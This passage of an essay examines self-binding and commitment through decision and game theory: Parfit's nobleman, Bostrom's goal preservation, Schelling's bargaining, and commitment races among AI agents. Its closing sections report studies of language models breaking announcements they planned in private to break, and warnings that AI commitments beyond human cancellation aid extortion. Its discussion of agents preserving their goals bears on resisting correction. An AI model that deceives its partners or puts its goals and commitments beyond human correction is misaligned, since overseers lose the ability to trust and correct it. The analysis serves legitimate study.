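Self-binding could be a tactical exception in both of these cases, since the savers got their money back and Ulysses got home. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a deeper case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he later asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as no longer existing.

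Suppose that in middle age the nobleman does ask his wife to revoke the document. Expected utility theory doesn't determine whether his earlier or later goals should count. He was right to sign given the preferences he had as a young man, and he is right to try to get out of it given the preferences he has now. Ulysses is an easier case because he wants to get home before and after the song. The nobleman may never regain his ideals, so he may never again be glad that he signed.

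Even by the young man's own standards, whether he should bind himself depends on why his preferences would change. If he thinks he might learn that the peasants would soon lose the land to moneylenders, he should keep the power to change the plan, because he wants to help them. If he thinks that comfort will make him selfish, he has a reason to sign. It may be hard to tell which kind of change has occurred, since a man who has become selfish can easily persuade himself that he has good reasons for changing the plan.

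Suppose signing the document is worth 8 by the young man's standards. Keeping control of the land is worth 10 if he keeps his ideals, because he could then distribute it more carefully, and 0 if he doesn't. He should sign if the probability of keeping his ideals is below 80 per cent. If his older self would instead use the land to oppress the peasants, an outcome worth −10, he should sign if the probability of keeping his ideals is below 90 per cent.

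### Preserving one's goals

The young nobleman would have needed the document less if he could have been sure of keeping his ideals. Bostrom lists goal preservation as a convergent instrumental goal because an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later. He considers goal preservation in a sense more fundamental than survival, since a program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive as long as something continues to pursue its goals.

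An agent that expects its goals to change can, instead of preserving them, limit what its later self is able to do, at least where that self would act against its present aims. Preserving goals and acquiring resources, both on Bostrom's list, can therefore conflict. A yearly risk of losing its goals gives an agent much the same reason to accumulate less as a yearly risk of being shut down, because whatever it saves may go to a later self with different goals.

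*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives a strong version of the usual argument for goal preservation, claiming that an agent that cares only about maximizing its utility function will never choose an action it foresees would alter that function. This claim is too strong. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it changes her goal to pressing the right button, and pressing the right button changes it back. With ten presses, she will press the left button five times if she lets her goal change, and not at all if she protects it.

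Bostrom also gives several reasons for an agent to change its own goals. It might want to become more compassionate, or other agents might care what its goals are. It might also delete part of its utility function to save storage space if that part is very unlikely to affect a decision.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) make a more basic objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The case for instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality, since it is supposed to apply whatever an agent's ends are. They argue that abandoning a goal does not involve failing to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

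Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button today, and she doesn't press it. She paints today, while she has the goal, and stops tomorrow, when she no longer has it. On this argument, she is never means-irrational.

The argument resembles a point about instrumental rationality. On one common view, rationality forbids only the combination of having an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* notes that an agent can escape this combination by dropping the end. Dropping the end would make the agent consistent, but it would not show that doing so was a good way to serve that end.

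The best reply comes from a critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, who argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she knows she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it, so keeping the goal is a necessary means to achieving it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that one will later lack the means to a goal, but they make an exception when the means is having the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal when it goes unmet. The critic answers that means-irrationality is the failure to take the necessary means, whether or not the agent still has the goal when it goes unmet.

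The critic seems right about Marian. Her goal is for the wall to be painted, and it will stay unpainted whether she loses interest or throws away her paint. The exception is more plausible for a goal that someone wants to achieve only if she still has it when the time comes. A woman who plans to have soup tomorrow may want it only if she still feels like soup then. If so, losing her appetite for it would not make her worse off.

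Another participant in the discussion expresses the difference in symbols. An agent might maximize the expected sum of V₀(s_t), judging every future state s_t by its current values, or the expected sum of V_t(s_t), judging each state by the values it will have then. The first agent has a reason to protect its current values. The second would want, if it could, to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy. Southan replies that the paper doesn't assume either kind of agent or predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. He also accepts that preserving a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and that AI systems might preserve their goals for reasons other than means-rationality.

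If the objection were correct, it would also apply to Ulysses. If the song made him stop wanting to get home before he steered for the rocks, he would have made no instrumental mistake by staying untied. Southan could reply that drowning is bad for Ulysses whatever he wants, so he had a separate reason to use the ropes. But that reply doesn't work for the superintelligence in the paper, which is assumed to have no well-being. For such an agent, the case for self-binding depends on whether its goals concern what happens after it stops having them.

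### A bias towards keeping desires

Gallow reaches a more favourable conclusion about goal preservation than about most of Bostrom's list. Suppose his agent with randomly drawn desires can keep or change them before choosing between two prizes, a and b. If she changes them, she will choose a.

If she cares only about the prizes, keeping her desires can't make her worse off. If she prefers a, she will get it either way, but if she prefers b, she will get it only if she keeps her desires. If she tosses a coin when indifferent, she will keep her desires three quarters of the time.

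She might also care about whether her desires change, in which case she could bring about three results: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, or changing them and getting a. If she keeps her desires, she gets the better of the first two. If the value of each result is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, one of those two will be the best of the three with probability 2/3, which biases her toward keeping her desires. Gallow expects the same bias in many other decisions, though not all, and warns that other considerations may outweigh it. The bias also doesn't determine what she would do to stop people from changing her desires, since those people might help her satisfy her desires in other ways.

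The bias comes from having more options. If she keeps her desires, she can expect to get whichever prize she now prefers, but if she changes them, her later self will always choose prize a. If the change is unavoidable but she can remove prize a beforehand without penalty, she can force her later self to take prize b, which is better by her present standards whenever she prefers b. An agent with random desires would therefore remove the option half the time, whereas an ideal agent with fixed desires, acting alone, would never gain by doing so.

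## How an extra option can hurt when others respond to it

An ideal agent with fixed preferences can still gain from losing an option if other agents respond to what it is able to do. The commander who burns his ships is one example, but the reason is easier to see in a smaller case with two players who have two choices each.

In economics, a *game* is a situation in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. A player's *best response* is the choice that gives it the best result, given the others' choices. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the others'. For example, two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road are in a Nash equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right.

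### A game in which losing an option pays

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, used the following game in an experiment on commitment. A leader and a follower each choose S or C. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

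The payoffs resemble those of two firms selling the same product. For both firms, C means producing a moderate amount. S means flooding the market if the firm is the leader and producing little if it is the follower. If the leader plays S and the follower plays C, they produce too much in total and both do badly.

Suppose the leader and the follower choose at the same time. C is better for the leader whatever the follower does, since it gives him 6.40 rather than 4.80 if she plays S, and 3.20 rather than 1.60 if she plays C. The follower can work out that he will play C, so she plays C too, which gives her 4.80 rather than 3.20. The leader therefore gets 3.20.

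If the leader loses option C and the follower knows this, she knows he can only play S. Her best response is also S, which gives her 2.40 rather than 0.80. The leader gets 4.80, 1.60 more than he got with both options, and the follower's payoff falls from 4.80 to 2.40.

Merely promising to play S wouldn't work. If the follower believed the promise and played S, the leader could get 6.40 by breaking it, so she has no reason to believe him. But he wouldn't have to lose C altogether. A penalty of more than 1.60 for playing C would make S better for him whatever she did, so he would never incur the penalty.

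The subset argument assumes that an option is worth the same whatever else is in the choice set. Here, S is worth 1.60 to the leader when he also has C, because the follower then plays C, but 4.80 when S is all he has. If r(A) is the follower's response to a choice set A, the leader can expect

max over a in A of u(a, r(A)).

Adding an option gives an agent more actions to choose from, but it may also change others' response, r(A). The subset argument would apply if r(A) stayed the same.

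### Having an option and being thought to have it

The follower responds to what she believes about the leader's options, and she could be wrong. His payoff therefore depends on two things:

| | She believes he has C | She believes he has only S |
|---|---|---|
| He has C | 3.20 | 6.40 |
| He has only S | 1.60 | 4.80 |

In either column, having C raises his payoff by 1.60. The subset argument holds within each column because the follower's behavior is fixed there. Her belief that he has C lowers his payoff by 3.20, whether or not it is true. When he has C and she knows it, his net loss is therefore 1.60.

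An option therefore can't do this kind of harm if nobody suspects that the leader has it. Deleting an option in secret can't help, and it leaves the leader with 1.60, the worst result in the table.

The leader will play C if he can, so the follower should play S whenever she thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that he can't. But the leader would most like to keep C while she believes it is gone, so she has good reason to doubt him if he says he has given it up.

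Deceiving the follower may be harder for a computer program. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate another, for example by using an AI agent's source code, and so predict what it will do. A follower who can predict the leader's move has less need to know what options the leader has. If the follower had simulated the leader, a program that always played S could keep C and still get 4.80, while a program that would play C could get only 3.20, however well it had hidden the option from everyone else.

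### When knowing less pays

Free information can't hurt an ideal agent acting alone, because the agent can ignore it. In a game, other players may expect the agent to use the information, and their response can leave the agent worse off.

Suppose the follower in the worked game sees the leader's move before choosing. The leader can now expect her to play S if he plays S and C if he plays C, so he plays S and gets 4.80. She gets 2.40, half of what she got when she couldn't see his move.

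Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, describe the same effect when two manufacturers can produce any amount. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output, and production is free. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one manufacturer, the follower, sees the other's output before choosing her own, the leader makes 6 units. The follower's best response is to make 3, so the price falls to 3, and he earns 18 while she earns only 9. She might wish she could ignore what she saw and make 4 anyway, but the leader knows that would earn her only 8.

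If she could look without the leader suspecting it, he would still make 4 units and she would still earn 16. As with an extra option, the harm comes from what the other player believes.

Information can also hurt both players. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, discusses a game by the economist Martin Osborne whose payoffs fit the following story. An inventor can build a plain machine that is sure to work or one of two ambitious machines, only one of which will work. Each is equally likely to be the right one. Meanwhile, an investor decides whether to back her. His payoff comes first:

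| | Plain machine | Ambitious machine that works | Ambitious machine that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| He backs her | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| He keeps his money | 1, 0.8 | 1, 1.2 | 1, 0 |

If the inventor doesn't know which ambitious machine will work, guessing gives her an average of 1.5 with his backing and 0.6 without it. The plain machine is better in both cases, so she builds it, he backs her, and each gets 2.

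Now suppose she finds out which ambitious machine will work, and the investor knows she has. She will build it whether or not he backs her, so he keeps his money. His payoff falls to 1 and hers to 1.2. If he hadn't known, he would have backed her, and she would have got 3.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to the usual practice of comparing the equilibria of two different games in such cases. He argues that both situations should be part of one larger game, and proves that a player can't then be worse off at equilibrium if only her own information improves. The inventor's case fits this result. If the investor's beliefs stay the same, learning which machine will work raises her payoff from 2 to 3 when he thinks she doesn't know, and from 0.8 to 1.2 when he thinks she does. Learning openly can still hurt her, because the investor then learns something too.

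Wheeler argues that free information can hurt even an agent acting alone if the agent's uncertainty is a range of probabilities rather than the single number that Good's theorem assumes.

Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that almost any game allows some small change that gives a player more information but a lower payoff. This is less surprising than it sounds, because they count only the total amount of information and let it change in any way. For example, a garage might replace its written test for mechanics with one that is more accurate overall but worse at identifying the applicants it most needs to avoid. An agent acting alone could make the same mistake. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which is about gaining extra information, because the garage has exchanged one source of information for another.

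### A shortcut that slows everyone down

Sometimes everyone gains the same option and ends up worse off. Bertschinger and colleagues illustrate this with *Braess's paradox*. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel to work by one of two routes, through town A or town B. The road to A and the road from B to work each take one minute for every 100 drivers using them. The road to B and the road from A to work each take 45 minutes, however busy they are. In equilibrium, half the drivers take each route, and every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

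A four-minute road then opens from A to B. Even if all the drivers use the road from B to work, going from A to work through B takes 4 + 40 = 44 minutes, less than the 45 minutes on the direct road. Reaching B through A also takes at most 44 minutes. Everyone therefore goes through both towns, and the journey now takes 40 + 4 + 40 = 84 minutes.

The shortcut is still useful to each driver. If only one person could use it, her journey would take about 44 minutes. When everyone uses it, a driver who gives it up alone takes 85 minutes instead of 84. She is worse off because other people have the option, so she would gain if the road were closed to everyone, but not if she alone avoided it. Oesterle and Sharon's *Socially Optimal Non-Discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games* looks for restrictions of this kind, which apply equally to all players and lead to the best equilibrium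 for society.

Information about the shortcut can do similar harm. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that it is open, and anyone who finds it closed wastes four minutes. Drivers who know only this will ignore it, and their journeys will take 65 minutes. If they all learn in advance whether it is open, they will all use it when it is, and the average journey will take

0.1 × 84 + 0.9 × 65 = 66.9 minutes.

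### How often deleting an option helps

These examples show that losing an option can help, but not how often it does. *How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?*, a post on an online forum, describes a simulation of two-player games with random payoffs between 0 and 1. The simulation found each game's Nash equilibria, deleted one of a player's options, and found the equilibria again. Deleting an option usually helped the player who lost it less than a third of the time, but it helped the other player about half the time.

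Deleting an option helped its owner most often when both players had many options, such as six each. It usually didn't help when the owner had many options and the opponent had few.

A deletion that doesn't help the owner may also do no harm. In the worked game, two of the four possible deletions change nothing:

| Option deleted | Where play ends (leader, follower) | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
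|---|---|---|---|
| None | C, C | 3.20 | 4.80 |
| Leader's C | S, S | 4.80 | 2.40 |
| Leader's S | C, C | 3.20 | 4.80 |
| Follower's C | C, S | 6.40 | 3.20 |
| Follower's S | C, C | 3.20 | 4.80 |

The simulation started with games in which each player had three options. When a reader asked why it left out smaller games, the author agreed to add them.

The author suggests that powerful players have an incentive to restrict weaker ones. But restricting an opponent can hurt the player who does it, as it would if the follower deleted the leader's option C. *When does restricting your opponent's freedom hurt you?* (Pei, 2016) gives an example in which a player who can delete only a limited number of her opponent's options does best to delete none.

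Many games have more than one equilibrium, so the simulation's results also depend on how the author weighted them. The author treated them as equally likely and compared the average payoffs before and after each deletion. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver gets 3 if only the other swerves, 2 if both swerve, 1 if only he swerves, and 0 if they crash. There are three equilibria: he goes straight and the other swerves, the reverse, or each swerves half the time. They give him 3, 1 and 1.5, for an average of about 1.8. If he visibly loses the ability to swerve, the other driver will swerve and he will get 3. By the simulation's method, this is a gain of about 1.2, but the first driver gains nothing if the other was going to swerve anyway.

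Random payoffs may not resemble real situations either. In the simulation, one player's payoffs have no connection with the other's, whereas real people are often rivals or partners. In a two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, losing an option can never help a player, because each player's equilibrium payoff is the most they can guarantee themselves, and losing an option can't raise that guarantee. The leader in the worked game gains from losing C only because he and the follower both want to avoid the outcome in which he plays S and she plays C.

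Real options also tend to resemble one another, so an agent that loses one may still have a close substitute. But an agent deciding what to give up can look for an option whose loss would help it. The simulation, as its author describes it, included no such search, so it may underestimate how often giving up a well-chosen option could help an agent.

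## Commitment and burned bridges in bargaining

In the worked game, the leader lost option C. A real bargainer has to find a way to lose an option and then convince the other side that it is gone. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) studies how people do this when a better deal for one side is worse for the other, but both prefer any of a range of deals to none. Each side would concede more if it had to, and the other knows it, so nothing determines which deal they reach. Schelling's answer was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

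In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection from 1993, Schelling says he had the idea of binding oneself in bargaining in graduate school, then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Myerson (2009) argues in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that Schelling's attention to commitment, timing and information decisively influenced later game theory.

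### The house buyer's bet

In Schelling's main example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. If he just says he won't pay more, the seller has no reason to believe him, because he would still gain by paying $18,000. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house.

Buying the house for $18,000 would now cost him $23,000 including the forfeit, which is $3,000 more than it is worth to him. Even at $16,001 he would lose $1,001. The seller can therefore sell for $16,000 or not sell to him at all. If the least she would accept is $15,000, she should sell. The buyer then pays no forfeit and gains $4,000, compared with $2,500 if they had split the difference at $17,500. His bet is a tactical exception, since giving up some options leaves him with more money.

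The forfeit has to be big enough. If the house is worth v to the buyer and his limit is p, he will never exceed the limit as long as the forfeit F satisfies

F ≥ v − p,

which is $4,000 here. With a forfeit of $3,000, he would still buy the house at any price below $17,000. A seller who knew this could hold out for $16,900, and the buyer would pay $19,900 in all, including $3,000 to the third party. He would have done better with no bet.

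Schelling also saw how the seller could undo the bet. She can tell the third party that she is about to sell for $16,000, in which case the third party will get nothing. The third party should then accept even a small payment, such as $100, to release the buyer, which would return the buyer and seller to their original bargaining positions. The bet therefore helps the buyer only if the third party is harder to bargain with than he is. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that reaching them all would cost too much, and he imagines firms whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

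### What a commitment needs to work

As in the worked game, the restriction helps only if the other side knows about it. Otherwise it is, in Schelling's words, "a needless surrender of flexibility".

The restriction also has to be hard to reverse, both for the person who made it and for anyone the other side could pay or persuade. It has to be in place before the other side makes a conflicting commitment. If the seller has already bound herself to accept no less than $19,000, the buyer's bet leaves no price that both can agree on.

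Finally, the restriction has to leave the other side something worth accepting. If the seller's minimum is $17,000, the bet prevents a sale that would have benefited both of them. Buyers often don't know the minimum. Suppose it could be anything between $12,000 and $20,000, all equally likely. A buyer who commits to a limit of p can then expect to gain

(p − 12,000)/8,000 × (20,000 − p).

The best limit is still $16,000, which gives him an even chance of gaining $4,000, or $2,000 on average. But if he and the seller had revealed their limits and split the difference, he would also have gained $2,000 on average, and they would never have missed a worthwhile sale. If he knew that her minimum was between $14,000 and $16,000, the same limit would be sure to succeed, and he would gain $4,000 rather than the average of $2,500 from splitting the difference. Commitment therefore works best for a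 bargainer who knows a lot about the other side.

### Unions, agents and Cortés's ships

Schelling thought union officials sometimes use this tactic. Suppose they want a wage of $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. They persuade their members that the company can afford $2 and that any negotiator who settles for less is incompetent. The officials then can't accept less without losing their positions, and management faces a strike that the officials can no longer prevent.

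This tactic can fail in the same ways as the buyer's bet. Management may not notice the members' mood, may have made its own public promise first, or may be unable to pay $2. It can also give the officials a way out by replacing part of the wage with benefits that are hard to value in money, so that the members can't tell whether their negotiators gave in. Schelling adds that a principle, such as matching the cost of living, supports a firmer commitment than an arbitrary figure like $2.07½.

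Sending an agent can make a restriction harder to reverse. Suppose a company's directors authorize an agent to pay $16,000 for the house and can't meet again for several months. The seller can't get a higher price by arguing with the agent or offering him money, because the agent has no authority to pay more. Government negotiators gain a similar advantage when a law fixes their position and the legislature won't reconvene in time to change it. An agent may also have different incentives from the person it represents. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

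These examples illustrate the idea but don't test it. Schelling warned that an observer can seldom tell whether someone used such a tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident. Union members, for example, may be angry for reasons unrelated to their officials' strategy.

In the most famous case of a destroyed retreat, Hernán Cortés wrecked his ships on the coast of Mexico in 1519. He wrote to Emperor Charles V the following year that he had run them aground on the pretext that they were no longer seaworthy, and historians generally regard the popular story that he burned them as a later invention. He was worried about his own men, some of whom were loyal to the governor of Cuba and wanted to sail back. He mainly removed their option of leaving, so the episode is weak evidence about how an enemy responds to a commitment. The move also wasn't completely irreversible, because his men saved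 sails, rigging and ironwork and later used them in the boats they built to besiege the Aztec capital.

### Whether a blurred view ruins a commitment

Other people rarely see exactly what a bargainer has done. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) argued that even slight noise in observing the first move eliminates the advantage of moving first. In the worked game, the leader gets 4.80 by playing S when the follower can see his move, and 3.20 when she can't. Now suppose she gets a report of his move that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If she is certain that he will play S, she will treat a report of C as an error and play S anyway. But then he would play C, which would get him 6.40, so she would be wrong to be certain. The only equilibrium in *pure strategies*, meaning strategies that leave nothing to chance, is for both to play C.

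In reply, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that this conclusion depends on excluding *mixed strategies*, in which players choose at random with set probabilities. If the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time, a report of C is equally likely to be true or false, so the follower has no reason to prefer either response. Suppose she plays S after 49 per cent of such reports and after every report of S. The leader then does equally well with S or C, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. His expected payoff is about 4.78, almost as much as if she saw his move perfectly. With 10 per cent noise, his expected payoff in the corresponding equilibrium is 4.60.

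The game also has a mixed equilibrium in which the leader nearly always plays C, so Van Damme and Hurkens needed a further theory of which equilibrium players will reach. Their theory selects the one that favours the leader. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended part of the reply to games with many players. In nearly all such games, at least one outcome that rational players could reach with perfect observation can still be approximately reached when the noise is small.

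*The Fragility of Commitment* shows that a leader's commitment can lose its value even when the follower can see the move clearly. In many standard games, if looking reduces the follower's payoff even slightly, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if nobody could observe the move. A follower who is sure what she would see won't look, and a leader who knows this has no reason to keep to a move that benefits him only if she sees it. Commitment regains its value in models where players are less than fully rational.

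### What people do in experiments

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 economics students in Berlin, with 40 in each of three treatments. Half were leaders and half were followers, and nobody met the same partner twice. In the two noisy treatments, the leader hid his choice inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The number determined whether the report on the outside of the envelope was true. The table gives the number of leaders, out of 20, who committed by playing S:

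| Round | No noise | 1 per cent noise | 10 per cent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

With 10 per cent noise, most leaders began by playing C, as Bagwell's argument predicts, but they moved towards S as they gained experience. Huck and Müller then ran a ten-round session with 22 other students and the same level of noise. Three of the 11 leaders played S in the first round, and nine played it in each of the last three rounds. The other two said that C seemed less risky.

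Commitment worked because followers mostly believed the reports. In the noisy treatments, followers played C in only 16 of the 212 cases where the report was S. In the fifth round with 1 per cent noise, 18 of the 19 leaders who committed got 4.80. These results are inconsistent with the pure equilibrium, in which followers ignore reports. The leaders' choices in the final rounds were consistent with the mixed equilibrium, but reports of C were too rare to show whether followers behaved as it requires.

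Without noise, the number of leaders who committed fell after the third round. Huck and Müller think the students understood the game quickly and got bored, though they also mention that some leaders may have wanted to be fair.

People are slower to learn to make a commitment that seems to go against common sense. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009), pairs of students in Copenhagen divided 100 points. Each student demanded a number of points, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. Player A made his demand first, but player B could decide beforehand not to look at it. If A knows B will look, he can demand 99 and expect her to settle for 1. If he knows she won't look, the obvious division is 50 each.

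At first, fewer than 40 per cent of the B players chose not to look, but by the end of 15 rounds more than 85 per cent chose not to. When A couldn't find out whether B had decided to look, ignorance had no strategic value, and most B players chose to look from the beginning. Players therefore learned to obtain useful information faster than they learned to avoid harmful information. Someone who negotiates for a house once or twice in their life gets much less practice than these players did.

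### When both sides commit

Schelling imagined buyers and sellers who bargain by letter, where a signed offer binds the sender before it arrives. If both sign incompatible offers and the letters cross, they lose the sale. In the house example, suppose the buyer can commit to paying at most $16,000 and the seller can commit to accepting at least $19,000. They split the difference at $17,500 if neither commits. The table shows how much each would gain, with the buyer first:

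| | Seller stays flexible | Seller commits |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer stays flexible | $2,500, $2,500 | $1,000, $4,000 |
| Buyer commits | $4,000, $1,000 | 0, 0 |

The buyer and seller should each commit if they think there is less than a 60 per cent chance that the other will. In one equilibrium, each commits 60 per cent of the time, so they lose the sale 36 per cent of the time. Each then gains $1,600 on average, compared with $2,500 if neither could commit, even though being able to commit would help either of them if the other couldn't.

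As Schelling observed, fear of deadlock can restrain people from making commitments. But it also gives an advantage to a bargainer who can't receive messages. If the seller knows that the buyer will never hear about her commitment, she can't expect it to stop him from making his own. After a deadlock, both sides would like to undo their commitments, but they may fail to because each wants the other to give way.

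Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, studied players who can also bind themselves not to make commitments later. They assumed that each restriction slightly lowers the player's payoff. In some games where one equilibrium is best for both players, they reach it without restricting their actions. This doesn't solve the problem in the house sale, because the buyer and the seller want different prices.

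Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries about races to commit first, especially among advanced AI systems. His argument concerns *consequentialists*, meaning agents that care about the consequences of their options but not about whether someone maliciously created the situation they face. Once the seller has bound herself to a price of $19,000, a consequentialist buyer will pay it, since a gain of $1,000 is better than nothing. Each side therefore gains by committing before the other. If both hurry, they may commit before they know enough about each other, like the buyer who has to set his limit without knowing the seller's minimum.

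*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post about artificial superintelligence, originally proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still thought the proposal might prevent a small conflict between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

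A compulsory delay before commitments take effect might also help, since both sides could notice a conflict and withdraw their commitments. But each would still prefer the other to withdraw first, so a delay could just postpone the contest.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Schelling remarked that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Computer programs might have one, because they can show each other their code. They can then make *conditional commitments*, which depend on what the other side has committed to do.

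The standard example of conditional commitment uses the prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gains nothing by committing to cooperate unconditionally, because the other player will defect. But suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate, and a player who submitted anything else would get at most 1, because the other player's program would defect. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, credit this solution to Moshe Tennenholtz.

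The solution is fragile. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that early versions required an exact match, so a single extra space could make two cooperative programs defect. Other programs try to work out what their opponents' code does, but according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), this analysis was so unreliable that the leading entries in a 2013 tournament of such programs ignored their opponents' code.

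DiGiovanni and Clifton apply conditional commitments to private information. In their example, one country demands territory from another without knowing how strong the other's army is. The second country could prevent a war by letting inspectors see that its army is strong, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. It may therefore refuse inspection and have to fight. With a conditional commitment, it could agree to reveal everything only if the first country had bound itself not to exploit what it learned. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents that can disclose information and make commitments in this way can reach fully efficient agreements, but they acknowledge that current systems can't do this. Their theorem also allows many less efficient equilibria, so transparency doesn't guarantee cooperation.

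Readable code wouldn't settle the price of the house either. Suppose the buyer's program holds out for $16,000 but gives in to any seller whose program has an unbreakable minimum of $19,000. This program avoids deadlock, but a seller who knows the buyer will use it should submit one with exactly that minimum. If the buyer's program never gives in, he may get a better price, but he risks deadlock against an equally stubborn seller. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* mentions research on restrictions guaranteed not to harm any party, which would remove part of this danger.

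Commitments in code also have to satisfy Schelling's conditions. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that they don't work well when others can't inspect all the code, or when its owner can change it afterwards. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical. Language models are especially difficult to inspect because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that even experts can't read like ordinary instructions.

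One way around this is to have a language model write a readable program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote Python programs to play games such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program received its opponent's code before playing, analysed it and adapted its strategy. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players instead publish their strategies in ordinary prose, which a language model interprets. The model can then recognize that two strategies contain similar promises of conditional cooperation even if their wording differs. But prose can be ambiguous, and Schelling warned that any visible loophole weakens a commitment.

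An AI agent's public announcement is a much weaker commitment than a program it can't change. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading language models write a private plan, announce an action and then act, in six games of ten rounds each. The models had usually planned to break the announcements they broke, and in the settings with the most deception, more than 90 per cent of the broken announcements were already in the private plan. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another.

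Anyone who could read the private plans would therefore have known about most of the broken promises in advance, though models might plan differently if they knew that others were reading. Shi and colleagues also found that some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as non-binding. The resulting differences in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

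*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put language models in charge of countries in simulated nuclear crises. A Claude model reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85 per cent of its games, a Gemini model in 71 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 62 per cent. Gemini was the most inclined to use unpredictability as a threat, but its erratic behaviour led others to distrust it, and it did less well than Claude. The models might behave differently if real lives were at stake.

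*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to commit could also help AI agents make threats or carry out extortion. Others may believe an AI agent's commitment only if no human can cancel it, which gives people a reason to hand over decisions they would otherwise keep. They then could not correct a commitment that turned out to be disproportionate or mistaken. If many agents' commitments depend on one another, a few triggered by accident could set off many more.

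## How gaining power provokes opposition

Gaining power can leave an agent worse off than if it had gained nothing, because others may see the gain as a threat and unite against the agent. The way others respond is also why giving up an option can help a bargainer.

### From a gain to a response

Suppose a landowner in a dry valley keeps buying wells. His neighbours notice and start to wonder what he will do when he owns them all. If he used the wells against them, it would cost them 100, and they can stop him now by spending 10 on a well of their own. They should do so if

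q × 100 > 10,

where q is the probability that he is hostile. The threshold is therefore 10 per cent. If their plan had only an even chance of working, it would be 20 per cent.

Another purchase can make the neighbours revise their estimate of his intentions. Suppose they start by thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that he is hostile, and that 60 per cent of hostile landowners would buy another well but only 20 per cent of harmless ones would. When he buys one, the probability that he is hostile rises to

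(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 14 per cent.

They should now stop him, although he is probably harmless. The purchase may also increase the damage he could do. If hostile use would now cause them a loss of 250, the threshold for stopping him falls to 4 per cent, and they should stop him even if they still think there is a 5 per cent chance that he is hostile.

The neighbours might prefer to wait and learn more. Suppose that in a year they will know for certain whether he is hostile, but stopping him will then cost 40. If the chance that he is hostile is 14 per cent, waiting has an expected cost of about 5.5, less than the 10 it would cost to stop him now. But if he will own every well by then and nobody will be able to stop him, waiting has an expected cost of about 14, so it is better to stop him now. An agent is therefore most likely to provoke opposition when its next gain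 could put it beyond anyone's control.

### Power, threat and insecurity

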